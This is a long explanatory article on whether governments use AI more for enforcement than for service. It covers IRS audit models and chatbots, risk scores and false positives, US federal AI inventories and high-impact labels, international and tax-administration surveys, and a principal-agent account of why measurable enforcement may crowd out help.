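# Why governments use AI for enforcement, and what that does to power

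## What counts as enforcement, service and power

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to run tax systems, pay benefits, police streets, guard borders and answer the public's questions. Some programs look for people who break rules. For example, a tax office ranks returns by how suspicious they look, a benefit office flags claims that may be fraudulent, and a border agency compares faces with a watchlist. Other programs help people get information, care or money that the state owes them. Critics argue that governments have put catching rule-breakers ahead of helping people, and that this shifts more power from citizens to states as AI improves. The claim is partly disputed, because enforcement is ahead in tax, policing and border work but not in most overall counts of government AI. Much of the dispute is about which uses count as enforcement.

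### Two tools in one tax office

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a model called the Line Anomaly Recommender since March 2021 to help choose which mid-sized corporations to audit. For every line of a company's tax return, the model estimates a figure from the other lines and compares it with the figure the company reported. Bigger gaps produce a higher risk score. Staff then review the model's output and send the returns they consider high-risk to auditors, if any are available. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog, describes this process in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025).

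The IRS also runs bots that answer taxpayers. It had 11 voice bots and two chatbots in June 2025, and they handled nearly 25 million sessions in that year's filing season, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. One chatbot, on the IRS payment pages, explains notices and takes one-time payments in English or Spanish.

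The audit model is an enforcement use of AI. Enforcement uses find, rank, track or sanction suspected rule-breaking, and they include fraud detection and surveillance. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Stanford law professors Engstrom and Ho (2019) also count audits and investigations that may lead nowhere, with good reason, since defending yourself takes time and money even when the agency clears you.

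The chatbot is a service use, meaning AI that helps people get information, care, money or decisions from the state. An internal use helps officials with office work and does not act directly on the public. The IRS, for example, has tools that read sixty-year-old computer code, describe how it works and draft a modern replacement. Government inventories list each application, whatever its size, as one "use case".

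These labels describe what a tool is for, so a tool that serves people badly can still be a service tool. The National Taxpayer Advocate, the official who represents taxpayers inside the IRS, reports in *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) that IRS voicebots completed only 17% of their calls that season. Most of the other callers moved on to a human or dropped off the line. The payment-page chatbot belongs to the department that collects overdue tax, which had no performance measures for its chat tools, according to TIGTA's audit *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). The chatbot is still a service use because it singles nobody out.

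### The five-task classification

Three classes are enough for arguing about the claim, but researchers have divided the field more finely. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 157 use cases it found in 2019 by the task each tool supports. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues wrote it for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

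| Task | What the tools do | Example | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Identify or prioritise targets of enforcement action | Predicting which tax returns or health claims break the rules | Enforcement |
| Regulatory research, analysis and monitoring | Collect or analyse information that shapes policy | Analysing reports of bad reactions to drugs | Internal |
| Adjudication | Support decisions on benefits or rights | Catching errors in disability rulings | Depends on the tool |
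| Public services and engagement | Provide services or communicate with the public | A housing department chatbot | Mostly service |
| Internal management | Manage staff, purchasing and technology | Countering cyberattacks on agency systems | Internal |

Enforcement in this scheme is broader than the word suggests in public argument. It includes food-safety inspectors who use predictions to decide where to test, which is not what critics of the surveillance state usually have in mind.

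The adjudication row is hard to classify because it can include tools with nearly opposite purposes. The Social Security Administration has a tool that identifies disability claims that officials will probably grant in full, so that those claimants can skip a hearing. That is plainly a service. A tool that identified claims to refuse would belong in the same row.

### Three hard cases

Identity checks at benefits portals often match a claimant's live photo to an identity document. Engstrom and colleagues classify face recognition at borders and airports as enforcement, while the IRS classifies its own identity check for online accounts as taxpayer service. Both choices are defensible because the technique is similar but the consequences differ. A check is part of the service if failing it only sends the claimant to another way of proving identity, and it is enforcement if failing it freezes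 a payment or sends the claimant's name to investigators.

A refund-fraud filter is harder, because it protects the people it delays. The IRS ran 76 filters in the 2025 filing season that screen returns for signs that a thief has filed in someone else's name, as described in TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026). The agency generally holds the refund until it can confirm that the return is genuine. Officials argue that this is kinder than letting a thief's return through, since a victim then waits about 18 months for the IRS to sort out the mess. That is a fair point about the filter's value, but the filter still flags suspected fraud and withholds money, so it is an enforcement use whose costs fall partly on honest people. Those costs are real. In the 2026 season the IRS suspended 2.6 million returns for suspected identity theft,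 and employees answered 19% of calls to the line where people confirm their identity by phone, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026). (The IRS says most people confirm online.)

In 2026 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began piloting AI review of requests for medical treatment. This use belongs under adjudication in the five-task scheme. If the software's job is to pick out requests that fall outside the coverage rules, it does the same work as a fraud filter, one step earlier, and is closer to enforcement than to service, even though nobody accuses the patient of anything. Software that only speeds up approvals would be a service use. An inventory entry that reads "supports review of requests" does not show which kind of software is in use.

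### How a risk score works

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a person, claim or return is to break a rule, and officials use it to choose which cases to check. To build a scoring model, an agency traditionally starts with cases whose outcome is known, such as tax returns it has already audited. A statistical procedure finds the combination of entries that best separates the returns with errors from those without, and the agency uses that combination to score new returns. The IRS has scored individual returns this way since 1969, using a formula called the Discriminant Index Function, and staff receive the returns in descending order of score. The IRS and TIGTA disagree about whether the formula is AI. The IRS maintains that it is not, while TIGTA classes it as supervised learning, the standard name for fitting a model to cases with known answers.

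A score of this kind can only be as good as the cases used to build it. If an office had only ever audited restaurants, it would have no records of how dentists cheat. The IRS addresses this problem with research audits of a statistically representative group of taxpayers. Engstrom and Ho similarly propose that all agencies set aside a random set of cases for humans to decide without the machine, then compare the results. Agencies can also end up with too few new cases. IRS officials told GAO that staff cuts would mean fewer audits, and possibly too little data on audit outcomes to retrain the models.

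Newer models such as the Line Anomaly Recommender work without known outcomes. They flag returns that are unusual compared with others, which may turn up new schemes, but an unusual return may still be correct.

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which a person or claim is flagged. Lowering it catches more rule-breakers but also produces more false positives, which are people or claims wrongly flagged as breaking a rule. When rule-breaking is rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags even if the model is good. Suppose that 10,000 of a million benefit claims break the rules, and that a model flags 90% of those and only 2% of the honest ones. It flags 9,000 bad claims and 19,800 honest ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged claims are honest.

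The IRS identity-theft filters show the same pattern. In the 2024 processing year, 52% of the returns they selected were legitimate, yet the legitimate returns selected that calendar year were 1.4% of all returns filed. Both figures are accurate, so critics of the filters can cite the first and defenders the second. TIGTA also reported that after the IRS stopped exempting one group of returns from some of the filters, selections in that group rose from 78,000 to 263,000 and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. On those figures, the filters held roughly 114,000 more legitimate returns and about 71,000 more that the IRS had not cleared. Fraud was rising at the time, so the change in the filters may not explain all of the increase.

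The designers' goal matters as much as the cut-off. In an IRS pilot, a new model for selecting individual returns brought in more tax per hour of auditing than the existing method, but also led to more audits that found nothing to change. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight you give to the people audited for nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model when TIGTA reported in May 2025.

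People often confuse risk scores with fixed rules. In a fixed rule, a person writes the condition in advance ("if income exceeds this limit, stop the payment"), and anyone can read it. A machine-learning model that produces risk scores may combine hundreds or thousands of variables, and even its engineers may not be able to say why a particular case scored high.

Data matching compares two records and flags differences, such as a pension that the fund reported but the taxpayer did not. It requires no prediction, but both records must arrive on time. In the 2024 season, people filed about 15 million returns reporting pension income before the funds' forms had arrived.

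A generative assistant such as ChatGPT writes new text in reply to a question. It doesn't score people, and its typical failure is a fluent but wrong answer. The chatbot on the IRS payment pages is simpler. It gives preprogrammed responses, and TIGTA found 44 keywords or questions that it failed to recognise.

Several of the best-known scandals in automated government, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, came from fixed rules and data matching, not machine learning. They are good evidence about what happens when an agency automates accusations, but weaker evidence about AI in particular. The filters that hold American tax refunds pose the same problem, because they can apply criteria and minimum dollar amounts without machine learning.

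### Two kinds of state power

The sociologist Michael Mann argued in 1984 that people confuse two kinds of power when they call a state strong. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions. For example, when employers deduct income tax from wages, the state collects from millions of people without sending anyone to their doors. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with society. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, though he had no means of reaching most of them. Modern democracies have enormous reach, but their rulers need the consent of legislatures and courts.

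Most enforcement AI appears to add to infrastructural power. A better audit model, for example, changes who pays the tax the law already requires, which many citizens would welcome. But that power could become more despotic if officials no longer have to justify their decisions, because unexplained decisions are hard to contest. The law generally requires an agency to explain why it denied a benefit, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that many advanced models are not fully explainable.

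Concentration of power is a separate idea, meaning that fewer people can decide for others and fewer can stop them. The IRS is a small example of how AI could affect it. The agency shrank from about 102,000 employees before the 2025 filing season to roughly 74,000 a year later. In October 2026 its chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of those who remain (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The team that oversees the agency's AI told GAO that it had lost over three quarters of its staff in 2025. This is evidence of weaker checks inside one agency, but it falls well short of showing that anyone has gained unchecked power, because courts, Congress and two sets of outside auditors can still intervene.

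### Three separate questions

The critics' claim runs together three questions, and the answer to one does not fix the answers to the others.

Whether enforcement is the main use of AI depends on the measure. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 AI use cases: 59 for internal efficiency, 43 for tax compliance and fraud, and 24 for taxpayer service. Enforcement had nearly twice as many use cases as service, but the agency's 13 bots probably reach more people than all its audit models combined. The categories also overlap. A few of the "efficiency" tools rank tax returns by risk, and the agency's chief data officer acknowledged that they could be counted in either group. GAO also found AI tools for building criminal cases that the inventory had left out, so the enforcement figure is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

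If enforcement does come before service somewhere, the reason might be a preference for control. Enforcement might also be easier to justify in a budget. The IRS estimated that one audit model could lead to about $26 million a year in additional tax assessments by freeing 14 employees to do audits, and it had no comparable estimate for its chatbots. For a tax agency, the reason may simply be that its main job is collecting tax.

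Whether AI shifts power between the state and its citizens doesn't depend only on how many enforcement tools a government uses. Even where these tools are a small minority, one of them could shift power if it covers the whole population and nobody can contest its output. A government could also run dozens of fraud models under strict courts and a well-staffed appeals office and leave the balance of power about the same.

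## What government inventories and surveys show

Since 2019, researchers and governments have published several counts of AI in public agencies. Enforcement is the most common use in some counts and ranks well down the list in others. Its rank depends largely on which agencies a count covers, who did the count and how they sorted the tools.

| Count | Method | Most common use | Place of enforcement |
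|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, 2019 | Researchers' survey, 157 use cases | Research and monitoring | Second by task, first by policy area |
| US federal agencies, 2025 | Agencies' own reports, 3,611 use cases | Science | Law enforcement is fourth |
| US Department of Homeland Security, 2025 | Own report, 238 use cases | Law enforcement | First |
| US Department of Justice, 2025 | Own report, 315 use cases | Law enforcement | First |
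| OECD sample, 11 government functions | 200 examples from research and officials | Public-facing services | Oversight is well behind |
| European Union, March 2025 | Database of nearly 1,500 use cases | Public services and engagement | Behind services |
| Latin America and the Caribbean, March 2025 | Database of about 700 systems | Enforcement | First, in a broad category |
| Tax administrations, 2024 | Survey, 54 administrations | Detecting evasion and fraud | First |

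The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 mostly rich countries that collects statistics on how governments work.

### The US federal inventory

*Government by Algorithm* surveyed 142 US federal agencies in 2019 and found 157 uses of AI at 64 of them. Law enforcement was the most common policy area. When the same tools were sorted by task, regulatory research, analysis and monitoring came first and enforcement second. The rankings differ because a tool in the law enforcement policy area can do a task other than enforcement. A program that studies crime statistics, for example, counts as research.

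Agencies now list their own AI uses. An executive order from the last days of the first Trump administration required this, and Congress later made it law. Each agency reports to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, and OMB publishes a combined list. The list includes tools that agencies are still planning or testing, and about 9% of the entries in the 2025 edition are tools that agencies have already retired.

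That edition has 3,611 entries. Science is the largest category, followed by administration, information technology, law enforcement, and health and medicine, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Science ranks first only because of NASA, which listed 425 uses, up from 18 the year before. A NASA spokeswoman attributed the increase to changes in reporting, not to a major change in what the agency does. Without NASA's entries, law enforcement would still rank behind administration and IT. The exact ranking is uncertain, though, because agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of their entries.

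The inventory's "law enforcement" category is also narrower than the full range of enforcement uses. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, has two tools that find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. These tools look for rule-breaking, but an official probably wouldn't put them in the same category as the FBI's face matching.

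The government-wide ranking hides large differences between departments. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that law enforcement accounts for 54% of the Justice Department's entries (170) and 36% of Homeland Security's (86). Health and medical uses make up 45% of entries at Veterans Affairs (166) and 20% at Health and Human Services (89). At the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, 52% of entries (only 17) support services and benefits processing. Together, Justice and Homeland Security have 256 law enforcement entries, almost the same as the 255 health entries at Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services.

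Customs and Border Protection accounts for 49 of Homeland Security's 86 law enforcement uses of AI, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for 29, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The uses include a model that looks for anomalies in passports, software that sorts through data from smartphones, tools for processing tips and analysing social media, and three face recognition services that save ICE staff from searching for images online by hand. The department listed 70 "law and justice" uses in 2024, but under different categories, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 86 is real growth.

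Inventories list tentative plans alongside finished systems, so it matters how far along each tool is. Among federal uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still in the pilot phase or earlier. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, found that law enforcement accounts for about 62% of the Justice Department's deployed uses, and administration and IT for roughly 23%. Most of the projects the department is planning or piloting, however, are administrative or technical.

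Roughly 117 of the Justice Department's 188 AI tools in operation, or about 62%, serve law enforcement. Among the tools the department is planning or testing or has retired, about 53 serve law enforcement, or some 42%. If other departments follow the same pattern, law enforcement's share of all inventory entries understates its share of the AI now in operation. But Justice is only one department, and an unusual one.

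### Why the growth figures differ

Reports of how fast federal AI use grew between 2024 and 2025 differ because they compare the same 2025 list with different versions of the 2024 list. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the increase at 105%, and Brookings puts it at 69%.

OMB first released the 2024 list on 17 December 2024, with 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies (Werner, 2024, *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*). It later updated the file, and the summary in its *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) is dated 23 January 2025. Judging by Brookings' percentages, the fuller version had about 2,130 entries, so the 69% figure is the better one.

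The figure is still too high as a measure of new activity. Without NASA in either year, the increase is about 51%. Nine agencies also reported for the first time in 2025, and some of their tools may not be new. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the increase was "probably both" better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA".

The late entries in the 2024 list seem to have been riskier than the early ones. *AI in Action*, by the CIO Council, which brings together federal technology chiefs, says that about 13% of the 2024 uses could affect the public's rights or safety. Brookings gives 16.5%, or 351 uses. If the 13% refers to the first release, about 228 uses were flagged there, and roughly 123 of the 370 or so later entries were flagged, or one in three. Anyone who analysed the December file would have missed many of the tools that matter most to this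 argument.

### The high-impact label

OMB sets extra requirements for AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Under President Biden, agencies had to label a tool rights-impacting or safety-impacting if it controlled or significantly influenced certain outcomes. The second Trump administration merged the two labels into one, "high-impact", which applies when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must report how they test these tools, assess their effects, monitor them and handle appeals. They had until April 2026 to meet minimum risk-management standards or stop using the tools.

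The department with the most high-impact uses is Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. Government Executive reports that the department has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 list. Its 367 systems range from tools clinicians use during patient care to systems that help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services*). One high-impact entry summarises clinical data and another is a voicebot for call centres. A third has "automated enforcement" in its name, but it appears to be a cybersecurity product that polices computer networks.

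The high-impact list is a poor guide to how much enforcement AI a government has, because it covers uses where mistakes could hurt people, whether or not they involve enforcement. For example, a program that summarises a patient's records could do serious harm by leaving out an allergy.

Another reason Veterans Affairs leads is that it applies the high-impact label freely. It has flagged 59% of its entries, while Homeland Security has flagged 35 of its 86 law enforcement uses and the FBI nine of its 27. NASA has one high-impact use among 425 and says this is because most of its AI is still in research. FedScoop has questioned why the health department, which has the longest list, reports so few high-impact uses.

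Critics say the new test is too narrow. Suppose software ranks tips by urgency, and an agent reads the top ones and decides what to do. The agency can argue that the agent's judgement is the principal basis for any action, even if nobody reads the tips at the bottom. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. Friedler thinks the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole.

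Brookings found some evidence for this. It could match more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had labeled in 2024, 175 still had a label in 2025 and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, and the 32 include machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

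There is a case for the narrower test, because almost any office software influences decisions somehow, and a label that covers everything doesn't help reviewers decide where to start. The change also did less damage than critics might expect, since 85% of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 kept a label, and the total flagged rose from 351 to 445. But the uses Brookings could match, flagged or not, make up less than a third of the 2025 list, and nobody applied the old test to the new entries.

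The share of flagged uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Agencies also put 110 uses into a new class for those that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but the agencies have decided are not. With those added back, the share would be 15.4%, so the agencies' own exceptions account for most of the drop. The high-impact test may exclude more uses in the future. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes a memo in which the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category.

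Compliance has been weak even among the tools that agencies still label high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information. According to the Justice Department's inventory, the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, which include matching faces or other biometrics across large datasets and tracking vehicles across places and times. Hansen reports that other parts of the department were in a similar position, though they said the work was under way.

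An agency that leaves a field blank may still have safeguards. Veterans Affairs described its protections in less detail in 2025 than in 2024, and Friedler accepts that it may still have them but has "a lot less confidence" that it does. When the April deadline came, several agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain tools. Removing a label can be a fair correction, but it is also the easiest way to comply.

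### What the inventory leaves out

The inventory has the biggest gaps where surveillance is most likely. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies do not have to report national security uses. The Justice Department says its list is incomplete because laws and policies restrict what it can share. It applied the standards of the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records, and published only parts of the affected entries, including some for police systems.

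The list also excludes the tools of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration launched in early 2025 to use "modern technology" against waste, fraud and abuse. DOGE would presumably use AI to look for improper payments, which are payments that agencies should not have made or made in the wrong amount. It might equally use AI to decide which jobs and contracts to cut. The number of these tools, and how they divide between enforcement and internal use, is unknown.

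Some omissions were mistakes or worse. In February 2025, Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had at first left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system. The department's full 2025 list has 238 entries, so omissions on that scale mean a short list is not a reliable sign of restraint. Similar problems go back several years. GAO had earlier reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 agencies add required information.

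These gaps probably make enforcement look smaller than it is, but other gaps hide internal use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) says that reporting every use of ready-made commercial software individually is impracticable, so it lets agencies declare such uses in bulk. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot may appear as a single line in a bulk declaration. But Government Executive counted 102 individual entries involving some version of Microsoft's Copilot, so agencies differ on what they list separately.

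Adding the missing tools would therefore enlarge both groups. It is reasonable to guess that a complete federal list would include more enforcement tools. Whether law enforcement would then overtake administration is much less clear, because many administrative tools are missing too.

### Counts outside the United States

The most detailed international review is the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which examines 200 use cases across 11 functions of government. Public-facing services are the most common activity, followed closely by internal operations. Oversight and policymaking are less common. The functions with the most examples are public services, civic participation and the courts. Even in the courts, 16 of the 25 examples involve serving the public.

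The OECD's sample is weak evidence against the critics. The OECD collected its examples through desk research, meetings with officials and continuing data collection, and says its findings do not generalise to government AI as a whole. Governments tend to offer examples they are proud of, and a police force with a secret tracking system is unlikely to volunteer it. The categories of activity also overlap, since one tool can count as both a service and an internal operation.

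Sorting the same 200 cases by intended benefit gives a different picture. A quarter of the tools are meant to detect improper transactions or assess integrity risks, while 15% are meant to tailor services to people's needs. Enforcement seems to be ahead again by this measure, but many of the detection tools monitor the government and its suppliers. Portugal's Court of Audit uses AI to decide which public contracts to examine, and Chile's purchasing agency uses it to find irregularities in procurement. These tools count as enforcement because they are used to find rule-breakers, but they don't give officials much extra power over ordinary citizens and, if anything, make officials easier to check.

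Older tools may be missing as well. Officials told the OECD that some long-established applications have become so ordinary that governments no longer think to report them as AI. This is most likely in tax, because tax offices were using statistical models decades before anyone asked for an inventory. The argument in the United States over whether the IRS's 1969 scoring formula is AI shows how such a tool could be left out. The OECD did find and include many older systems, so it cannot tell how many are missing.

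Two larger databases allow a rough check on the OECD's sample. The European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch had recorded nearly 1,500 uses of AI in the European Union by the end of March 2025, and the largest category was public services and engagement. In a database of about 700 systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, enforcement is the largest category and public services the second largest. This is the only one of these counts across many countries and functions in which enforcement leads.

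The enforcement category in the Latin American database is broad. Besides predictive enforcement and help with inspections, it includes "smart recognition" and the registration and notarisation of data. A land registry that used AI to file deeds could be counted, though it would not be finding, ranking, tracking or punishing anybody. The OECD would divide the same tools between internal operations and oversight. So enforcement may well lead in Latin America, but its lead is probably smaller than it appears in the database and could vanish under a stricter definition.

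### Tax administrations

The international evidence that most clearly favours the critics comes from tax offices. The OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* (2025) uses a 2024 survey that more than 100 tax administrations completed, and reports on the 54 that belong to the OECD's Forum on Tax Administration. The answers are self-reported, and the OECD did not validate them. More than 70% of the 54 use AI, most commonly to detect evasion and fraud, followed by risk assessment and virtual assistants.

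The published percentages must describe only the administrations that use AI, although the heading in OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) suggests that they are shares of all administrations. That report gives 74.4% for fraud detection and 64.1% for risk assessment. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026) shows the same two uses and three more, at 59%, 43.6% and 41%, but puts fraud detection at 74.9%, apparently a misprint. All five percentages correspond to whole numbers of administrations if the total is 39, and 39 is 72% of 54. The last two columns below are calculated on that basis.

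| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Administrations | Share of all 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tax evasion and fraud | 74.4% | 29 | 54% |
| Assessing risk | 64.1% | 25 | 46% |
| Virtual assistants | 59.0% | 23 | 43% |
| Helping officials make administrative decisions | 43.6% | 17 | 31% |
| Recommending actions | 41.0% | 16 | 30% |

Six more administrations use AI for fraud detection than for virtual assistants. That lead is modest, and some of the fraud and risk systems may be the same software listed under two headings.

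The lead also depends on which chatbots count as AI. OECD figures from a separate international survey show that 70.7% of 58 tax administrations had a virtual assistant in 2023, up from 34.5% in 2018. Only 69.0% said they used AI, so at least one administration must have a chatbot that it does not regard as AI. There are probably many more, since only 23 of the 54 forum members reported AI in their assistants a year later. If every chatbot counts as AI, 41 of the 58 administrations have an AI service tool, well ahead of the number using AI to detect fraud. But then it would be only fair to count every kind of data analysis used for compliance, and nearly all of the 58 use analytical tools.

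Outside virtual assistants, only 12 of the 54 tax administrations use AI that deals directly with taxpayers, and four of those use it to help people file their returns. But most of the 54 can already fill in the whole return for many individual taxpayers, with data they have received from elsewhere, so the low numbers don't show that they neglect service. Filling in the return may be the most useful service a tax office can offer, and it need not involve AI.

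Estimates of how many tax offices use AI vary widely for similar reasons. *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026), from the International Growth Centre, a research group that advises developing countries, cites 48.5%. OECD figures for its forum members put the share above 90%, but that includes offices still introducing the technology. Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that, among the OECD's own members that use AI, 79% use it for enforcement and compliance. That is higher than 74.4% because the group is smaller.

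Across countries, an average of close to 30% of tax staff work on audit, verification and investigation, so an office that spread AI evenly across its staff would still have a good deal of enforcement AI. At the IRS, compliance and fraud tools make up 34% of AI use cases. By this measure, the IRS leans only slightly towards enforcement, though the comparison is imprecise because the 30% is an international average and counts staff rather than use cases.

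### Entries, money and people

These counts don't measure spending, and neither does the number of contracts. One fraud system could cost a department more than ten chatbots combined, yet count as a single use. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies gave details. This suggests that much of the money goes to outside firms, but it doesn't show which functions the money pays for.

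The maturity of governments' AI use is slightly better documented. The OECD regards public services and law enforcement as areas where governments use AI widely, while in public finance, regulation and policy evaluation they are mostly running isolated pilots. On this evidence, neither enforcement nor service is clearly ahead of the other.

Counting the people affected instead of the use cases could make either enforcement or public services look like the larger use of AI. Britain's tax authority recorded more than 5.48 million interactions with its digital assistant in 2024. Korea's tax service launched an AI helpline the same year and answered 98% of incoming calls, up from 26% in 2023. The helpline took 1.42 million calls, and its voice assistant handled about 74% of them, but it would be only one use case in an inventory.

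Enforcement tools can reach just as many people without their knowledge. OECD's *Tax administration* describes how Greece uses AI on satellite images to find undeclared swimming pools. A scan like that has to cover a great many houses to find a few such pools, and most of the other households will never hear about it. A count of contacts would leave these households out and make the helpline look far bigger by comparison, but someone worried about surveillance would count them as affected.

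### Where enforcement leads and where it does not

The critics' claim is strongest for police and border agencies. Homeland Security and Justice both report law enforcement as their largest category of AI use, and counting the tools they withheld or forgot to list would probably increase its lead. The claim also holds for tax, but only by a small margin and only if you leave out simple chatbots.

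Most of the available counts contradict the claim that governments in general use AI mainly for enforcement. Science, administration and IT are ahead of law enforcement in the US list, and services lead in the European database and the OECD's sample. The Latin American database is the exception. Defenders of government AI can fairly say that a typical inventory entry is closer to office software than to a surveillance camera.

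The data do not show whether enforcement's share is growing. Law enforcement ranked first among policy areas in 2019 and fourth in 2025, but researchers compiled the first list and agencies compiled the second, using different categories. The data also contain no information on money and almost none on how many people each function affects.

These counts also don't allow the comparison critics care about most, between catching people who break the rules and helping people get what the state owes them, because none has a category for the second. "Services" includes road forecasts, court chatbots and public consultations, while the medical tools at Veterans Affairs are listed under health, even though the state owes many veterans care. The closest category in the US list is benefits processing, and even that could include a model that looks for claims to refuse.

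## Explanations for putting enforcement first

A benefit office with access to the whole population's income records could use them to find people it is overpaying. It could also use them to find people who are entitled to benefits they have never claimed, a problem officials call non-take-up. If the office builds a tool to find overpayments but never builds one to find unclaimed benefits, there are at least seven possible explanations, and several could be true at once. Only some of them involve anyone wanting more control over citizens.

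### Measurable output

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or clear writing, so critics feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out. In the model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. The worker divides effort among the tasks, and effort on one makes effort on the others more tiring. A bonus therefore gets more work out of people but also shifts their attention toward the tasks that are measured.

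The same reasoning applies to government, with the legislature or finance ministry as the employer and the agency as the worker. James Q. Wilson explains in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989) that an agency's managers can't keep the money they recover. The bonus is therefore more likely to be a bigger budget or protection from cuts. Official savings claims correspond to the test scores.

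Here is a small example. An office checks claims, which produces a figure for money recovered, and helps people to claim, which produces no figure. Write *c* for the weekly hours staff spend on checking, *h* for the hours they spend on helping, and *a* for the reward per hour of checking. Staff add hours to a task until the next hour costs them as much effort as it earns. Suppose that this gives two equations:

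*c* + ½*h* − 60 = *a*

*h* + ½*c* − 60 = 0

Because of the halves, time spent on either task makes the other more tiring. Suppose also that an hour of checking is worth $20 to the public and an hour of helping is worth $50.

| Reward per hour of checking | Hours checking | Hours helping | Value the funder can see | Total value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | 40 | $800 | $2,800 |
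| $15 | 60 | 30 | $1,200 | $2,700 |
| $30 | 80 | 20 | $1,600 | $2,600 |

With a reward of $30, the office's measured results double and its staff work 20 more hours a week, yet the public gets $200 less. Every two extra hours of checking push out one hour of helping. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best reward captures this trade-off:

*a* = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

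B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work. The C terms describe how quickly each task becomes tiring, and an extra hour of measured work displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ hours of unmeasured work, which is half an hour here. The denominator shrinks the reward when staff dislike risk (*r*) and the measure is noisy (σ²). In the example, the numerator is 20 − ½ × 50 = −5, so the funder should, if anything, discourage checking. If an hour of help were worth only $20, the numerator would be 10 and a modest reward would be right.

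In the extreme case, where workers can shift effort freely between tasks, any reward for the measured task drives effort on the unmeasured one to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can time the job but can't measure care or good advice. They also recommend putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs. By that logic, a fraud unit with targets need not take effort away from the help desk if the help desk has its own staff and budget.

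Wilson sorted public bodies by whether managers can see what staff do and whether they can see the results. Tavich (2017) applied this scheme to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development in *Social sector productivity*.

| Type of agency or task | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example at the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying pensions |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice |
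| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people into work |
| Coping | No | No | Child protection |

Paying pensions is a service and one of the easiest tasks to measure, which is awkward for the simple argument that governments put enforcement first because it is easier to measure. Tavich adds that preventing pension fraud takes more discretion and is harder to observe. Ease of measurement doesn't always favour enforcement. An office can count the money it recovers and the claims it processes, but not the fraud it prevents or the people who never applied.

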